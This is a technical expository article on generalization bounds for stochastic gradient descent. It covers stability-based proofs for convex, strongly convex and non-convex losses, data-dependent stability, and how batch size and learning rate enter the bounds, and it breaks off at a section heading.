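# Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent and the Effect of Batch Size and Learning Rate

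## SGD, the generalization gap, and what a bound says about it

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks and many simpler statistical models. It adjusts the model's parameters in small steps, each computed from a few training examples instead of the whole training set. The goal is good performance on new data, and a generalization bound is a theorem that limits how much worse the trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Some bounds for SGD use stability, which is how little the result changes when one training example is swapped for another. Others use mutual information, which measures how much the learned parameters reveal about the training set, or PAC-Bayes theory, which compares a distribution over parameters with a prior chosen without the training data. Different bounds imply different effects of the batch size and learning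 rate, which must be chosen for every run of SGD, and some of these implications conflict with experiments.

### The update

Let S be a training set of n examples, each an independent draw from one unknown distribution, and let ℓ(w; z) be the loss of parameters w on example z. At step t, SGD picks a minibatch of b examples, averages their gradients into gₜ, and moves the parameters against that average:

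wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ

Let b be the batch size and η the learning rate. An epoch is one pass through the n training examples and takes n/b steps, so K epochs take T = Kn/b steps. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016) describes two popular ways of choosing examples: picking them at random at every step, or shuffling the training set and cycling through it. In practice η usually decreases during training, and the sum of the learning rates over all steps then replaces ηT.

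A minibatch drawn uniformly at random gives an unbiased estimate of the full gradient, as *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) notes, but the estimate is noisy. If the gradients of single examples have covariance C and b is much smaller than n, the average of b of them has covariance of about C/b. Over m steps in which the full gradient hardly changes, the parameters drift by ηm times that gradient, and the accumulated noise has covariance mη²C/b, which equals (ηm)(η/b)C. For a given amount of drift, then, the batch size and learning rate affect the noise only through η/b. This factor is called the noise scale, or the temperature in Smith, Elsen and De's *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020). A high ratio b/η therefore means little noise.

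### The gap and the excess risk

The training loss F_S(w) is the average of ℓ(w; z) over the n training examples. The expected loss F(w) is the average over the whole distribution. Nobody can compute it exactly, so experimenters estimate it on a held-out test set. The generalization gap is F(W) − F_S(W), where W denotes the parameters that SGD returns. Many papers call this the generalization error, and Hardt and colleagues define it with the opposite sign.

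What a user cares about is closer to the excess risk, F(W) − F(w*), where w* is the parameter setting with the lowest expected loss. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, split its expectation into two parts:

E[F(W) − F(w*)] = E[F(W) − F_S(W)] + E[F_S(W) − F_S(w*)]

The first part is the generalization gap and the second is the optimization error. The identity holds because w* does not depend on the sample, so its average training loss equals its expected loss.

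A small gap alone therefore does not guarantee low error on new data. An untrained network that guesses among ten classes is wrong about 90% of the time on both the training set and new data, so its gap is close to zero.

A model can also have a large gap and still be nearly as good as w*. Suppose 10% of labels are pure noise, so that even the best classifier errs on 10% of new examples. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that any model with zero training error then has a gap of at least 10 percentage points, however large n is. In the split above, such a model's optimization error is −10 points because it beats w* on the training set, and this can almost cancel the gap.

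The distinction between training error and the generalization gap matters in practice for batch size, because changing b can change both at once. A run that stops before fitting the training data may have a small gap for that reason alone.

### Assumptions on the loss

Most theorems about SGD require the loss to be well behaved as a function of w, and four such conditions are common. In the examples, x is an input vector and y is its label.

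- An L-Lipschitz loss has a gradient whose norm never exceeds L. The logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), with y = ±1, qualifies if no input has norm above L.
- A β-smooth loss has a gradient that changes by at most β times the distance moved. The squared loss ½(w·x − y)² qualifies, with β equal to the largest value of ‖x‖².
- A convex loss lies on or above each of its tangents: ℓ(u) ≥ ℓ(v) + ∇ℓ(v)·(u − v). The absolute error |w·x − y| is convex, though its kink keeps it from being smooth.
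- A γ-strongly convex loss lies above each tangent by at least (γ/2)‖u − v‖². Adding the penalty (γ/2)‖w‖² to any convex loss gives one.

Strong convexity implies convexity, but there are no other implications among the four properties. The squared loss is smooth but not Lipschitz on an unbounded parameter space, because its gradient grows with the error. A strongly convex loss is also not Lipschitz on an unbounded space, so theorems that assume both strong convexity and a Lipschitz constant usually restrict w to a bounded region.

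Deep networks do not satisfy the convexity condition. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, attribute this to the networks' layered structure, which produces many local minima, saddle points and flat plateaus. Theorems that assume convexity therefore prove nothing about deep networks, though they can still suggest what to look for in them.

### Average and worst cases, size and direction

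The training set and the minibatches are both random, so the generalization gap varies each time we draw a training set and run SGD. A bound in expectation limits the average gap over these repetitions. A high-probability bound holds for all but a fraction δ of them, and it usually grows only like log(1/δ) or its square root as δ shrinks. The basic stability and mutual-information bounds for SGD hold in expectation, while most PAC-Bayes bounds hold with high probability.

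Mey (2020), in *A Note on High-Probability versus In-Expectation Guarantees of Generalization Bounds*, shows how to convert between the two kinds of guarantee and how much the conversion weakens them. Excess risk is never negative, so by Markov's inequality, if its expectation is at most ε, then it is at most ε/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. An expected excess risk of 0.01 therefore becomes a guarantee of 1 at 99% confidence, which always holds for a loss between 0 and 1. With a logarithmic dependence on 1/δ, the bound would grow by a factor of about 4.6 instead of 100. The generalization gap can be negative, so even this loose conversion requires a bound on its expected absolute value.

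A bound can be judged by its value or by how it changes with the training setup. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, a bound above 1 is vacuous, meaning it rules nothing out. It may still rise and fall with n, T, b or η in the way the real gap does. Old bounds based on counting parameters are vacuous for large networks, but they shrink like 1/√n, and the real gap also shrinks as n grows.

Newer bounds can rise with the training set size n even as test error falls. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with batch size b = 1 and learning rate η = 0.1. They stopped each run once the network classified 99% of the training examples correctly by a set margin. Test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), while two published bounds based on weight norms rose at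 least as fast as n^0.68. The same bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the batch size used in a test can affect whether a bound appears to scale correctly with n.

The learning rate can have a similar effect. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) tracked the path norm, a complexity measure computed from a network's weights, as they corrupted a growing share of the training labels. A tenfold change in the learning rate of Adam, a relative of SGD, reversed the path norm's trend. Small changes to training like this barely affected test error in their experiments.

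An upper bound that rises with b does not prove that the gap rises with b, since the bound may be getting looser. Only a matching lower bound or a measurement can show whether the gap itself rises. A bound that moves in the opposite direction to the gap is still informative, because it evidently does not capture whatever drives the gap.

### Why the algorithm has to enter the bound

The classical approach, uniform convergence, bounds the generalization gap simultaneously for every parameter setting that an architecture allows, so the bound is the same whichever setting training selects. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed why this is too weak for large networks. They trained a network with about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes with n = 50,000 for training. Trained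 with SGD and no explicit regularization, it classified 100% of the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. They then replaced all the training labels with random ones and kept the training settings the same. The network again reached 100% on the training set, but its test accuracy dropped to 9.78%, which is chance level. The gap rose from about 14 percentage points to about 90 with no change in architecture or n. A bound that depends only on the architecture and n has to cover both cases, so it cannot go below about 90 points even for the network trained on the true labels. Making the bound depend on the algorithm through uniform stability, the largest expected change in loss when one training example is replaced, is not quite enough either, because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, uniform stability does not depend on the labels.

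The position has changed a good deal since 2016. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that PAC-Bayes bounds and a simpler, related kind of bound can distinguish training on true labels from training on random ones, because they weight parameter settings by a prior instead of treating them all alike. In the simplest version, the bound is the training error plus a term that grows with the compressed file size of the trained model and shrinks with n. One such bound limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters to at most 16.6%, with 95% confidence. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) extended the approach to language models with over 800 million parameters, and Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derived bounds that tighten as language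 models grow.

Sterkenburg and colleagues do not accept this as an explanation. They object that the simplicity of a single model depends on the encoding used to describe it, and that no theorem connects it to generalization the way older theorems do for the simplicity of a whole class. Wilson's bound holds for any prior chosen in advance, but it does not explain why training arrives at models to which that prior gives a high weight.

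For the study of SGD, the more immediate limitation is that compression bounds take the finished model as given. Wilson's recipe allows any optimizer, and b, η and T do not appear in the formula, so they can affect the bound only through the trained model. Explaining the effect of batch size requires a bound that depends on the steps of training.

### Two budgets

Comparing batch sizes requires deciding what to hold fixed. Under a fixed-epoch budget, every run trains for the same number of epochs K and processes the same number of examples, so a larger batch means fewer steps. Under a fixed-step budget, every run takes the same number of steps T, so a larger batch means more passes through the data. Smith and colleagues also consider an unlimited budget, in which each run continues until test accuracy stops improving.

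With n = 50,000, b = 128 and η = 0.1, the ratio b/η is 1,280 and an epoch has 391 steps, rounded up. Training for 256 epochs takes T = 100,000 steps, and the summed step size ηT is 10,000. The table gives three ways of doubling the batch.

| Run | b | η | b/η | K | T | ηT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 128 | 0.1 | 1,280 | 256 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Double b, same epochs | 256 | 0.1 | 2,560 | 256 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
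| Double b, same steps | 256 | 0.1 | 2,560 | 512 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Double b and η, same epochs | 256 | 0.2 | 1,280 | 256 | 50,000 | 10,000 |

The second and third rows have the same ratio, but the run in the second row can travel only half as far. If it does worse on the test set, the cause may be weaker noise or too little training. The third row removes the difference in distance, but it takes twice the computation and uses every training example twice as often.

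The arithmetic behind the table matters for theory too. Since T = Kn/b, the summed step size is

ηT = Knη/b = Kn / (b/η)

At fixed K, then, ηT is inversely proportional to b/η. The simplest stability and mutual-information bounds grow with ηT, so they shrink as b/η rises, which implies that large batches and small learning rates should generalize better. Experiments have often found the opposite. Smith and colleagues describe work from 2016 in which test accuracy often fell as the batch size rose at a constant learning rate, even when training continued until the loss stopped falling. The conflict is milder at fixed T and η, because ηT no longer depends on b, so a bound that contains only ηT and n does not change with b.

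We can therefore ask two questions about every bound on SGD. The first is how fast it grows with the number of steps T and shrinks with the number of examples n. The second is whether it rises with b/η when either K or T is held fixed, as it should to match the measured fall in test accuracy.

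## Uniform stability: following one replaced example through SGD

If a model has memorized a training example, a model trained without that example should have a higher loss on it. So if leaving the example out gives almost the same model, memorization cannot explain the low loss on it. Stability bounds make this idea precise by turning a limit on how much the model changes into a limit on the generalization gap.

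Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, defined several notions of stability and applied them mainly to methods that minimize a regularized loss. SGD makes random choices and usually stops before it reaches a minimum, so Hardt and colleagues adapted one of these notions, uniform stability, to randomized algorithms that run for a given number of steps. A randomized algorithm A is ε-uniformly stable if

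E[ℓ(A(S); z) − ℓ(A(S′); z)] ≤ ε

for every test point z and every pair of datasets S and S′ of size n that differ in one example. The expectation covers only the random choices inside the algorithm, such as the order of the examples. The datasets and the test point are the worst possible ones, so ε does not depend on the distribution of the data.

### Why stability limits the gap

The proof is short. Let S = (z₁, …, zₙ) be the training set, let z′₁, …, z′ₙ be further examples drawn from the same distribution, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be S with zᵢ replaced by z′ᵢ.

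- The example z′ᵢ is new to a model trained on S, so the expected loss on new data is E[ℓ(A(S); z′ᵢ)] for every i.
- The expected loss on the training example zᵢ is E[ℓ(A(S); zᵢ)]. Since zᵢ and z′ᵢ have the same distribution, exchanging them changes nothing, and this equals E[ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′ᵢ)].

Subtracting the second from the first and averaging over i gives the expected gap:

E[F(A(S)) − F_S(A(S))] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(A(S); z′ᵢ) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′ᵢ)] ≤ ε

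Every term on the right compares two datasets that differ in one example, so ε-uniform stability limits each term to ε.

This controls the gap only on average over training sets. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2018) gives the classical high-probability version for a loss in [0,1]. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is of order (ε + 1/n)√(n log(1/δ)). For n = 50,000, the factor √n is about 224, so even ε = 0.01 gives a vacuous bound. Later work reduced the order to ε + 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, and *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) proved that this rate cannot be improved for uniformly stable algorithms in general. With ε = 0.01, the improved expression is about 0.014 before constants. A high-probability guarantee for SGD must also account for the algorithm's own randomness, which Hardt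 and colleagues left for future work.

### Two runs that differ in one example

We still need to find ε for SGD. Hardt and colleagues run SGD with batch size b = 1 on S and on S′, from the same starting point and with the same sequence of random choices. Let Δₜ = ‖wₜ − w′ₜ‖ be the distance between the two runs after t steps. For an L-Lipschitz loss, the losses of the two final models on any test point differ by at most LΔ_T, so bounding the expected value of Δ_T is enough.

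With probability 1 − 1/n, SGD picks an example that the two datasets share. Both runs then follow the gradient of the same function, and the distance can still change because they do so from different points. In one dimension, if the loss has second derivative h between the two points, the step multiplies their distance by |1 − ηh|. In higher dimensions the eigenvalues of the Hessian play the part of h. The assumptions on the loss limit this expansion factor:

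- For a β-smooth loss, h lies between −β and β, so the factor is at most 1 + ηβ.
- If the loss is also convex, h cannot be negative, and the factor is at most 1 as long as η ≤ 2/β.
- If the loss is γ-strongly convex, h is at least γ, and the factor is at most 1 − ηγ as long as η ≤ 1/β.

With probability 1/n, SGD picks the example on which the datasets differ. The two runs may then move in opposite directions, each by at most ηL, which adds up to 2ηL to the distance. Writing κ for the expansion factor, we get the growth recursion

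E[Δₜ₊₁] ≤ κ E[Δₜ] + 2ηₜL/n

Solving this recursion for each of the three values of κ gives the three theorems of Hardt and colleagues. The theorems hold whether SGD picks an example at random at each step or goes through a shuffled training set.

### Convex losses

With κ = 1, each step adds at most 2ηₜL/n to the expected distance. Adding up T steps and multiplying by L gives

ε ≤ (2L²/n) Σₜ ηₜ

With n = 50,000, T = 500,000, L = 1 and a constant η = 0.01, the step sizes sum to 5,000 and the bound is 0.2. For a loss in [0,1], this is weak but not vacuous.

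With b = 1, K epochs take T = Kn steps, so at a constant learning rate the bound equals 2L²ηK, which does not depend on n. Ten epochs at η = 0.01 give 0.2L² whether the dataset has a thousand examples or a billion. To make the bound shrink as the dataset grows, one has to lower the learning rate or the number of epochs. The bound is proportional to η whether the number of epochs or the number of steps is fixed. With b fixed at 1, it therefore falls as b/η rises, but in the experiments test accuracy tends to fall too.

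The argument also works without the probability 1/n. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) fixes the order in which SGD visits the examples and considers replacing each example in turn. Replacing example i changes the loss by at most 2L² times the sum of the step sizes at the steps that use example i. Averaging over i counts every step once and gives the same bound, (2L²/n) Σₜ ηₜ, which now holds for each dataset and each order separately.

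A small learning rate lowers the stability term but slows down training. Hardt and colleagues worked out the best compromise for the average of the iterates w₁, …, w_T, whose stability bound is half as large. If the starting point lies within distance D of a minimizer of the training loss, the optimization error is at most D²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2. Adding the stability term ηTL²/n and choosing the best η limits the expected excess risk to

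(DL/√n) √((n + 2T)/T)

For D = L = 1 and the same n and T, the best learning rate is about 0.0003, which gives a bound of 0.0065. The classical analysis of a single pass gives DL/√n, or 0.0045. Judging by these bounds, further passes with small enough steps do little harm, but the theorem does not show that they help.

### Strongly convex losses

When κ = 1 − ηγ, every step on a shared example pulls the two runs together. The effect of one encounter with the differing example fades by this factor at each later step, so only about the last 1/(ηγ) steps matter. The geometric series adds up to at most 2L/(γn), and therefore

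ε ≤ 2L²/(γn)

for any T. With L = 1, n = 50,000 and γ = 0.01, this is 0.004. It is smaller than the convex bound as soon as the summed step size exceeds 1/γ, which at η = 0.01 happens after 10,000 steps.

The theorem concerns projected SGD, which keeps L finite by moving the parameters back into a bounded region whenever a step leaves it. When the strong convexity comes from a penalty (γ/2)‖w‖², a large penalty gives a small bound but also pulls the minimizer away from parameters that fit the data well, so the total error on new data may not improve.

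### Non-convex losses and the wait for the differing example

Without convexity, the expansion factor is 1 + ηβ, so distances can grow on every step. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) explains how this limits the choice of step size. The product of the factors is about exp(β Σₜ ηₜ), which reaches e^50,000 after half a million steps with β = 10 and a constant η = 0.01. For the product to grow only as a power of T, the summed step size must grow no faster than log T, which leads to steps of size c/t.

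Even then, encountering the differing example at the very beginning, when steps are large, would push the two runs far apart. But Hardt and colleagues observe that SGD usually takes many steps to reach any particular example. They assume that the loss lies in [0,1] and that ηₜ ≤ c/t, and choose a waiting time t₀ no larger than n.

1. The probability that SGD picks the differing example within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. In that case, assume the worst, a difference in loss of 1.
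2. Otherwise the two runs are still identical at step t₀. From then on, a gap that opens at step t grows by a factor of at most about (T/t)^(βc) by the end. Summing over t limits the expected distance to (2L/(β(n − 1))) (T/t₀)^(βc).
3. The stability bound is t₀/n plus L times this distance. A longer wait raises the first term and lowers the second, and the best choice is t₀ = (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) T^(βc/(βc+1)).

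Substituting this t₀ gives

ε ≤ [(1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1)] (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) T^(βc/(βc+1))

which is of order T^(βc/(βc+1))/n. The table evaluates it for n = 50,000, T = 500,000, L = 1 and c = 0.1.

| β | βc | Power of T | t₀ | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.50 | 316 | 0.013 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.75 | 12,600 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.83 | 42,900 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.99 | 432,000 | 8.7 |

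The bound is useful at β = 10 but vacuous once β reaches about 50. In the last row, the formula gives a wait longer than n steps, which the theorem does not allow, but no shorter wait would make the bound useful.

The good value in the first row has a drawback, because much of the stability comes from the parameters hardly moving. With c = 0.1, all 500,000 step sizes sum to about 1.37, against 5,000 for a constant rate of 0.01. Since no gradient has norm above 1, the parameters can never get further than 1.37 from where they started. The first epoch accounts for 1.14 of the sum and the other nine together for 0.23. By the end, the learning rate is 0.0000002.

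Practitioners rarely use such steps. When Ma and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, steps proportional to 1/√t gave faster training and better accuracy than steps proportional to 1/t. They then proved a stability bound that permits the larger steps for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by k multiplies the output by k^H for some fixed H. In these networks, only the direction of the weights affects the predicted class, so they tracked only the direction in the proof. A step of size η changes the direction as much as a step of η‖w‖^(H−2) would on the unit sphere. For H = 3, this effective step can shrink like 1/t while η shrinks only like 1/√t. The resulting bound grows more slowly than T and is proportional to 1/n.

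Their theorem requires that the labels be noisy and that the training loss, measured on the sphere, stay above half the lowest expected loss that any direction achieves. A network that fits its noisy training set perfectly violates the second condition, so the theorem doesn't cover interpolation, the hardest case to explain.

Any uniform-stability bound is also limited for large networks. Because ε does not depend on the labels, the same ε applies to correctly labelled data and to the random-label experiment, where the gap was about 90 percentage points. For that training procedure, ε for classification error therefore cannot be much below 0.9.

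Within these limits, the formulas show how some common techniques can make SGD more stable. According to Hardt and colleagues, weight decay at rate μ replaces β by β − μ in the expansion factor, and dropout, which sets a random part of the gradient to zero, lowers the effective L. They could not say whether momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one, helps or hurts. Lei and colleagues describe later work in which the stability parameter of Nesterov's accelerated method, a form of momentum, grows at least exponentially with T on some convex losses, but they prove stability for SGD with momentum.

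### What Hardt, Recht and Singer measured

In 2016 Hardt and colleagues also ran the thought experiment on real networks. They removed a random example from a training set, made a second copy in which that example replaced another one, and trained on both copies with the same random seed. Every 100 steps they recorded the distance between the two networks, layer by layer, and once per epoch they recorded training and test error. They did this for four combinations of data and model:

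- a small convolutional network on MNIST, with batch size 60;
- a network with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10;
- AlexNet, a larger convolutional network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs;
- a recurrent language model with two layers of 200 units on the Penn Treebank, a text corpus with 929,000 training words, with batch size 20.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used constant step sizes and no weight decay, dropout or data augmentation, and the network reached a test error below 20%. Halving the step size roughly halved the generalization gap, over both 20 and 60 epochs, whether the gap was measured in classification error or in the training loss. The convex bound 2L²ηK would suggest this result, although the network's loss is not convex. The result does not show that smaller steps give better models, because at any given epoch the run with half the step size has half the summed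 step size and may have fitted less of the training set.

The distance between the twin networks grew more slowly than linearly with the number of steps. The theory allows exponential growth for a non-convex loss with a constant step size, so the bound was very loose here. The distance and the generalization gap also tended to rise together, which supports using one to study the other.

In an experiment on ImageNet, the twin networks ended up considerably further apart when the differing example came at the beginning of each epoch than at the end. In a separate comparison on ImageNet, network size affected the gap much less than step size did.

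### Can better proofs improve these bounds?

The networks in these experiments were more stable than the theory guarantees. This could mean that the proofs give looser bounds than necessary, or that the assumptions also cover problems on which SGD is much less stable than it is on image classification.

For convex losses, the stability bound cannot be tightened without stronger assumptions. An example with a single parameter w shows this. Let the loss be ℓ(w; s) = Lsw, where each example s is +1 or −1 with equal probability. This loss is convex, smooth and L-Lipschitz. Its gradient does not depend on w, so steps on shared examples leave the distance between the two runs unchanged, and each step on the differing example adds exactly 2ηL. The stability parameter is therefore exactly (2L²/n) Σₜ ηₜ, which equals the upper bound. The generalization gap also grows with Σₜ ηₜ, because the expected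 loss on new data is zero for every w, while SGD keeps lowering the training loss by exploiting whichever sign happens to be more common in the training set. The expected gap is (L²/n) Σₜ ηₜ, half the stability bound. With the numbers used above, the expected gap is 0.1 and the bound is 0.2.

In *Stability of SGD*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved a lower bound of this kind for a loss that curves in most directions. The loss is quadratic near the origin and linear further out. The replaced example points in a direction where the quadratic part is flat, and all other examples are orthogonal to it. Nothing pulls the two runs back together along that direction, and the stability parameter is at least (L/2n) Σₜ ηₜ. They call this a corner case and take it as a sign that better bounds need further assumptions. For strongly convex losses, they gave an example where the stability parameter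 is at least 1/(16γn), so the 1/(γn) rate of Hardt and colleagues is also the best possible.

They looked for such assumptions in linear models. If the inputs vary enough in every direction they span, a penalty of only about 1/n⁴ is enough for an average-case stability bound that does not grow with T. However, the theorem also requires a learning rate no larger than a constant times the penalty. With a penalty that small and n = 50,000, the learning rate would be at most on the order of 10⁻¹⁹, and SGD would not move noticeably in any realistic number of steps.

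For non-convex losses with step size c/t and q = βc, Zhang and colleagues give a lower bound of T^q/(6n^(1+q)) when q < 0.1 and T > n, and an upper bound of 16L²T^q/n^(1+q). If both held, they would determine the rate in T and n up to constant factors, and the upper bound would improve on Hardt and colleagues' bound whenever T^(q/(1+q)) ≤ n.

But the upper bound cannot be right as stated, because the one-parameter example violates it. A linear loss is β-smooth for every positive β, so we can take β = 0.01, q = 0.1 and L = 1, which gives step sizes of 10/t. With n = 50,000 and T = 500,000, the stability parameter is 0.0055, but the formula gives an upper bound of 0.0004. A proof for shuffled data in a 2021 preprint by Zhang and colleagues shows how this can happen. It averages over the step at which SGD first picks the differing example. In each of these cases SGD has certainly picked the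 example, but the proof still multiplies the resulting distance by 1/n, as if the pick were uncertain. The lower bound does not depend on this argument, but it uses a loss that can exceed 1, so it is not directly comparable with the theorem of Hardt and colleagues. Their rate of T^(q/(1+q))/n therefore remains the one to use.

SGD can be less stable with a constant learning rate. Zhang and colleagues construct a smooth non-convex loss for which the stability parameter is at least e^(aT/2)/n² for some constant a > 0. The example relies on gradients that grow without limit. If the loss is L-Lipschitz, each run ends at most LηT from their shared starting point, so the stability parameter is at most 2L²ηT. This bound rules out exponential growth in the long run, but it has no factor of 1/n, so it doesn't improve with more data.

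Uniform stability can also fail to show that the gap vanishes when it does. Park, Simsekli and Erdogdu (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Localized ε-Covers*, study losses made of several strongly convex pieces. In their example, the uniform-stability bound stays above a positive constant after enough steps, however large n is. Their method, which does not use stability, gives a bound for the same problem that goes to zero as n grows and does not increase with T.

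### A convex bound that needs no early stopping

The convex stability bound goes to infinity with T unless the step sizes have a finite sum, and with a finite sum SGD may stop short of the minimum. In practice, people often train convex models to convergence without harm. Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2024), in *Convex SGD*, proved a bound that stays finite under these conditions. They assume the following:

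- The loss is convex and β-smooth for every example.
- The parameters have d dimensions and stay within a bounded convex region of radius R, and SGD projects back onto the region after each step.
- The gradient noise has variance at most σ² during training, and the gradients of single examples have variance at most σ*² at the best parameters w*.
- Step sizes are at most 1/β, and the output is the average of the iterates, weighted by step size.

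The expected gap is then at most

D²/(2 Σₜ ηₜ) + σ² (Σₜ ηₜ²)/(Σₜ ηₜ) + O((σ*R + βR²√d)/√n)

where D is the distance from the start to a minimizer of the training loss. The first two terms are a standard bound on the optimization error. With steps proportional to 1/√t they shrink like 1/√T, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the whole bound goes to zero as n and T grow, at whatever relative rates.

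The proof replaces the entire training set S, instead of one example, with an independent set S′. A run of SGD on S is also a run on S′ with an error in each gradient. This error is at most the largest difference between the average gradients on S and S′ anywhere in the region, which is of order (σ* + βR√d)/√n. Gradient descent with errors of this size still gets close to the minimum of the loss on S′, and S′ is new data for this run. Convexity keeps the errors from building up over time.

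The region has to be bounded because, without a boundary, the gap in the one-parameter example grows forever. If w must stay between −R and R, the gap cannot exceed LR times the average size of the surplus, or about 0.8LR/√n. Longer training may still be harmful before the gap levels off. Zhang, Teng and Zhang (2025), in *Generalization Lower Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*, find that the effect of longer training on smooth convex problems depends on whether a single parameter setting minimizes the loss on every example.

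Hendrickx and Olshevsky take the greatest difference over the whole region, which is a form of uniform convergence and introduces the factor √d. For 1,000 parameters and n = 50,000, √(d/n) is 0.14. For 1.65 million parameters, the size of the CIFAR-10 network above, it would be 5.7 even if the network were convex. Some dependence on d is unavoidable. They construct smooth convex losses on the unit ball for which the gap at the minimizer stays above 1/8 when n is fixed and d goes to infinity. Each example in this construction is a random string of d signs, and the minimizer fits coordinates on which all n training examples happen to agree. Such coordinates become likely only when d is of the order of 2ⁿ, so the construction falls far short of showing that the factor √d is necessary. Whether √(d/n) is the right rate for SGD is an open question.

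The bound also applies to minibatches, for which σ² is proportional to 1/b when b is much smaller than n. If the learning rate is constant and training continues indefinitely, the first term vanishes and the second tends to σ²η, which is proportional to η/b. The bound therefore falls as b/η rises, even without early stopping.

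## Stability bounds that use the data, and what they say about batch size

Uniform stability is a worst-case measure, so it is no smaller for easy data than for random labels. Bounds that average over the data can be much smaller when the training loss is low, and they do not need a limit on the gradient norm. Stability arguments also extend from single examples to batches of any size, so we can use them to compare batch sizes.

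### Averaging over the data

Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, introduced on-average model stability, which measures how far the learned parameters typically move when one training example changes. As before, let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the training set S with example zᵢ replaced by a fresh one. An algorithm A has on-average model stability ε if

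E[(1/n) Σᵢ ‖A(S) − A(S⁽ⁱ⁾)‖²] ≤ ε²

The expectation covers the draw of the data as well as the algorithm's random choices.

Averaging over i can make a large difference even for worst-case data. In *Select without Fear*, Nikolakakis, Karbasi and Kalogerias (2023) consider SGD that visits the examples in a fixed order, with a step size that starts each epoch at η₁ and then shrinks. Replacing the first example has the largest effect, because that example always gets the largest step. For a linear loss on vectors of d random signs, the uniform stability parameter after K epochs is 2Kdη₁, regardless of n. Averaging over i bounds the gap by (2d/n) Σₜ ηₜ. If the steps within an epoch are η₁, η₁/2, η₁/3 and so on, and n = 50,000, the averaged bound is about 4,400 times smaller.

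On-average model stability limits the gap by the same exchange of examples as before. The expected gap equals the average over i of E[ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S); zᵢ)]. Write Δᵢ for the distance between the two parameter vectors. For a β-smooth loss, the difference in loss is at most

‖∇ℓ(A(S); zᵢ)‖ Δᵢ + (β/2) Δᵢ²

An L-Lipschitz loss would allow us to replace the gradient norm by L. Lei and Ying use the training loss instead.

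### Training loss in place of the Lipschitz constant

If a loss is β-smooth and never negative, its gradient obeys

‖∇ℓ(w; z)‖² ≤ 2β ℓ(w; z)

This self-bounding property holds because moving from w by −∇ℓ/β lowers the loss by at least ‖∇ℓ‖²/(2β), and the loss cannot drop below zero. An example the model fits well therefore has a small gradient. The property also holds for the squared loss, which is smooth but not Lipschitz.

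Inserting the property into the expression above and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E[gap] ≤ ε √(2β E[F_S(A(S))]) + βε²/2

The gap is of order ε if the final training loss is of constant size, and closer to ε² if it is near zero.

The same property improves the estimate of ε. In the growth recursion, an encounter with the replaced example adds at most 2ηL to the distance between the two runs. For a convex loss that is non-negative and β-smooth, Lei and Ying replace L at step t by √(2βF_S(wₜ)), on average over the examples. For b = 1 and η ≤ 2/β, they obtain

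ε² ≤ (8eβ/n)(1 + T/n) Σₜ ηₜ² E[F_S(wₜ)]

where e is Euler's number. A run that reaches a low training loss quickly is therefore more stable than one that stays at a high loss.

The gain is largest when F(w*) = 0, meaning that some parameter setting w* has zero loss on all data. If η ≤ 1/(2β), a step on an example with loss ℓ reduces the squared distance to w* by at least ηℓ. This squared distance starts at D² and cannot become negative, so the expected training losses add up to at most D²/η over a run of any length. With T of order n and a constant learning rate, ε² and the final training loss are both of order 1/n, and so are the gap and the excess risk.

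For example, if β = 1, η = 0.5, D = 1 and T = n = 50,000, and the parameters are averaged over all steps, then ε is at most 0.021, the training loss is at most 0.00004, and the expected gap is at most 0.0004. For a Lipschitz loss with L = 1 and the same n, T and D, the best compromise that Hardt and colleagues found bounds the excess risk by 0.0077. That bound shrinks only as 1/√n, even when F(w*) = 0.

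Fitting the training set perfectly does not guarantee this fast rate. If some labels are random noise, F(w*) is positive even when a large model reaches zero training loss, and Lei and Ying's rate is then 1/√n. The distance argument also works for parameters that fit only the training set, with D as the distance to those parameters. A linear model usually needs much larger weights to fit random labels than to fit labels that follow a simple rule, so its bound is larger for random labels.

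Lei and Ying also cover losses with kinks, such as the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y w·x). A step on a shared example can then push the two runs apart even though the loss is convex, so the steps must be much smaller. They still obtain an excess risk of order 1/√n, but with about n² steps instead of n. For n = 50,000 that is 2.5 billion steps, ignoring constants.

### The effect of the starting point

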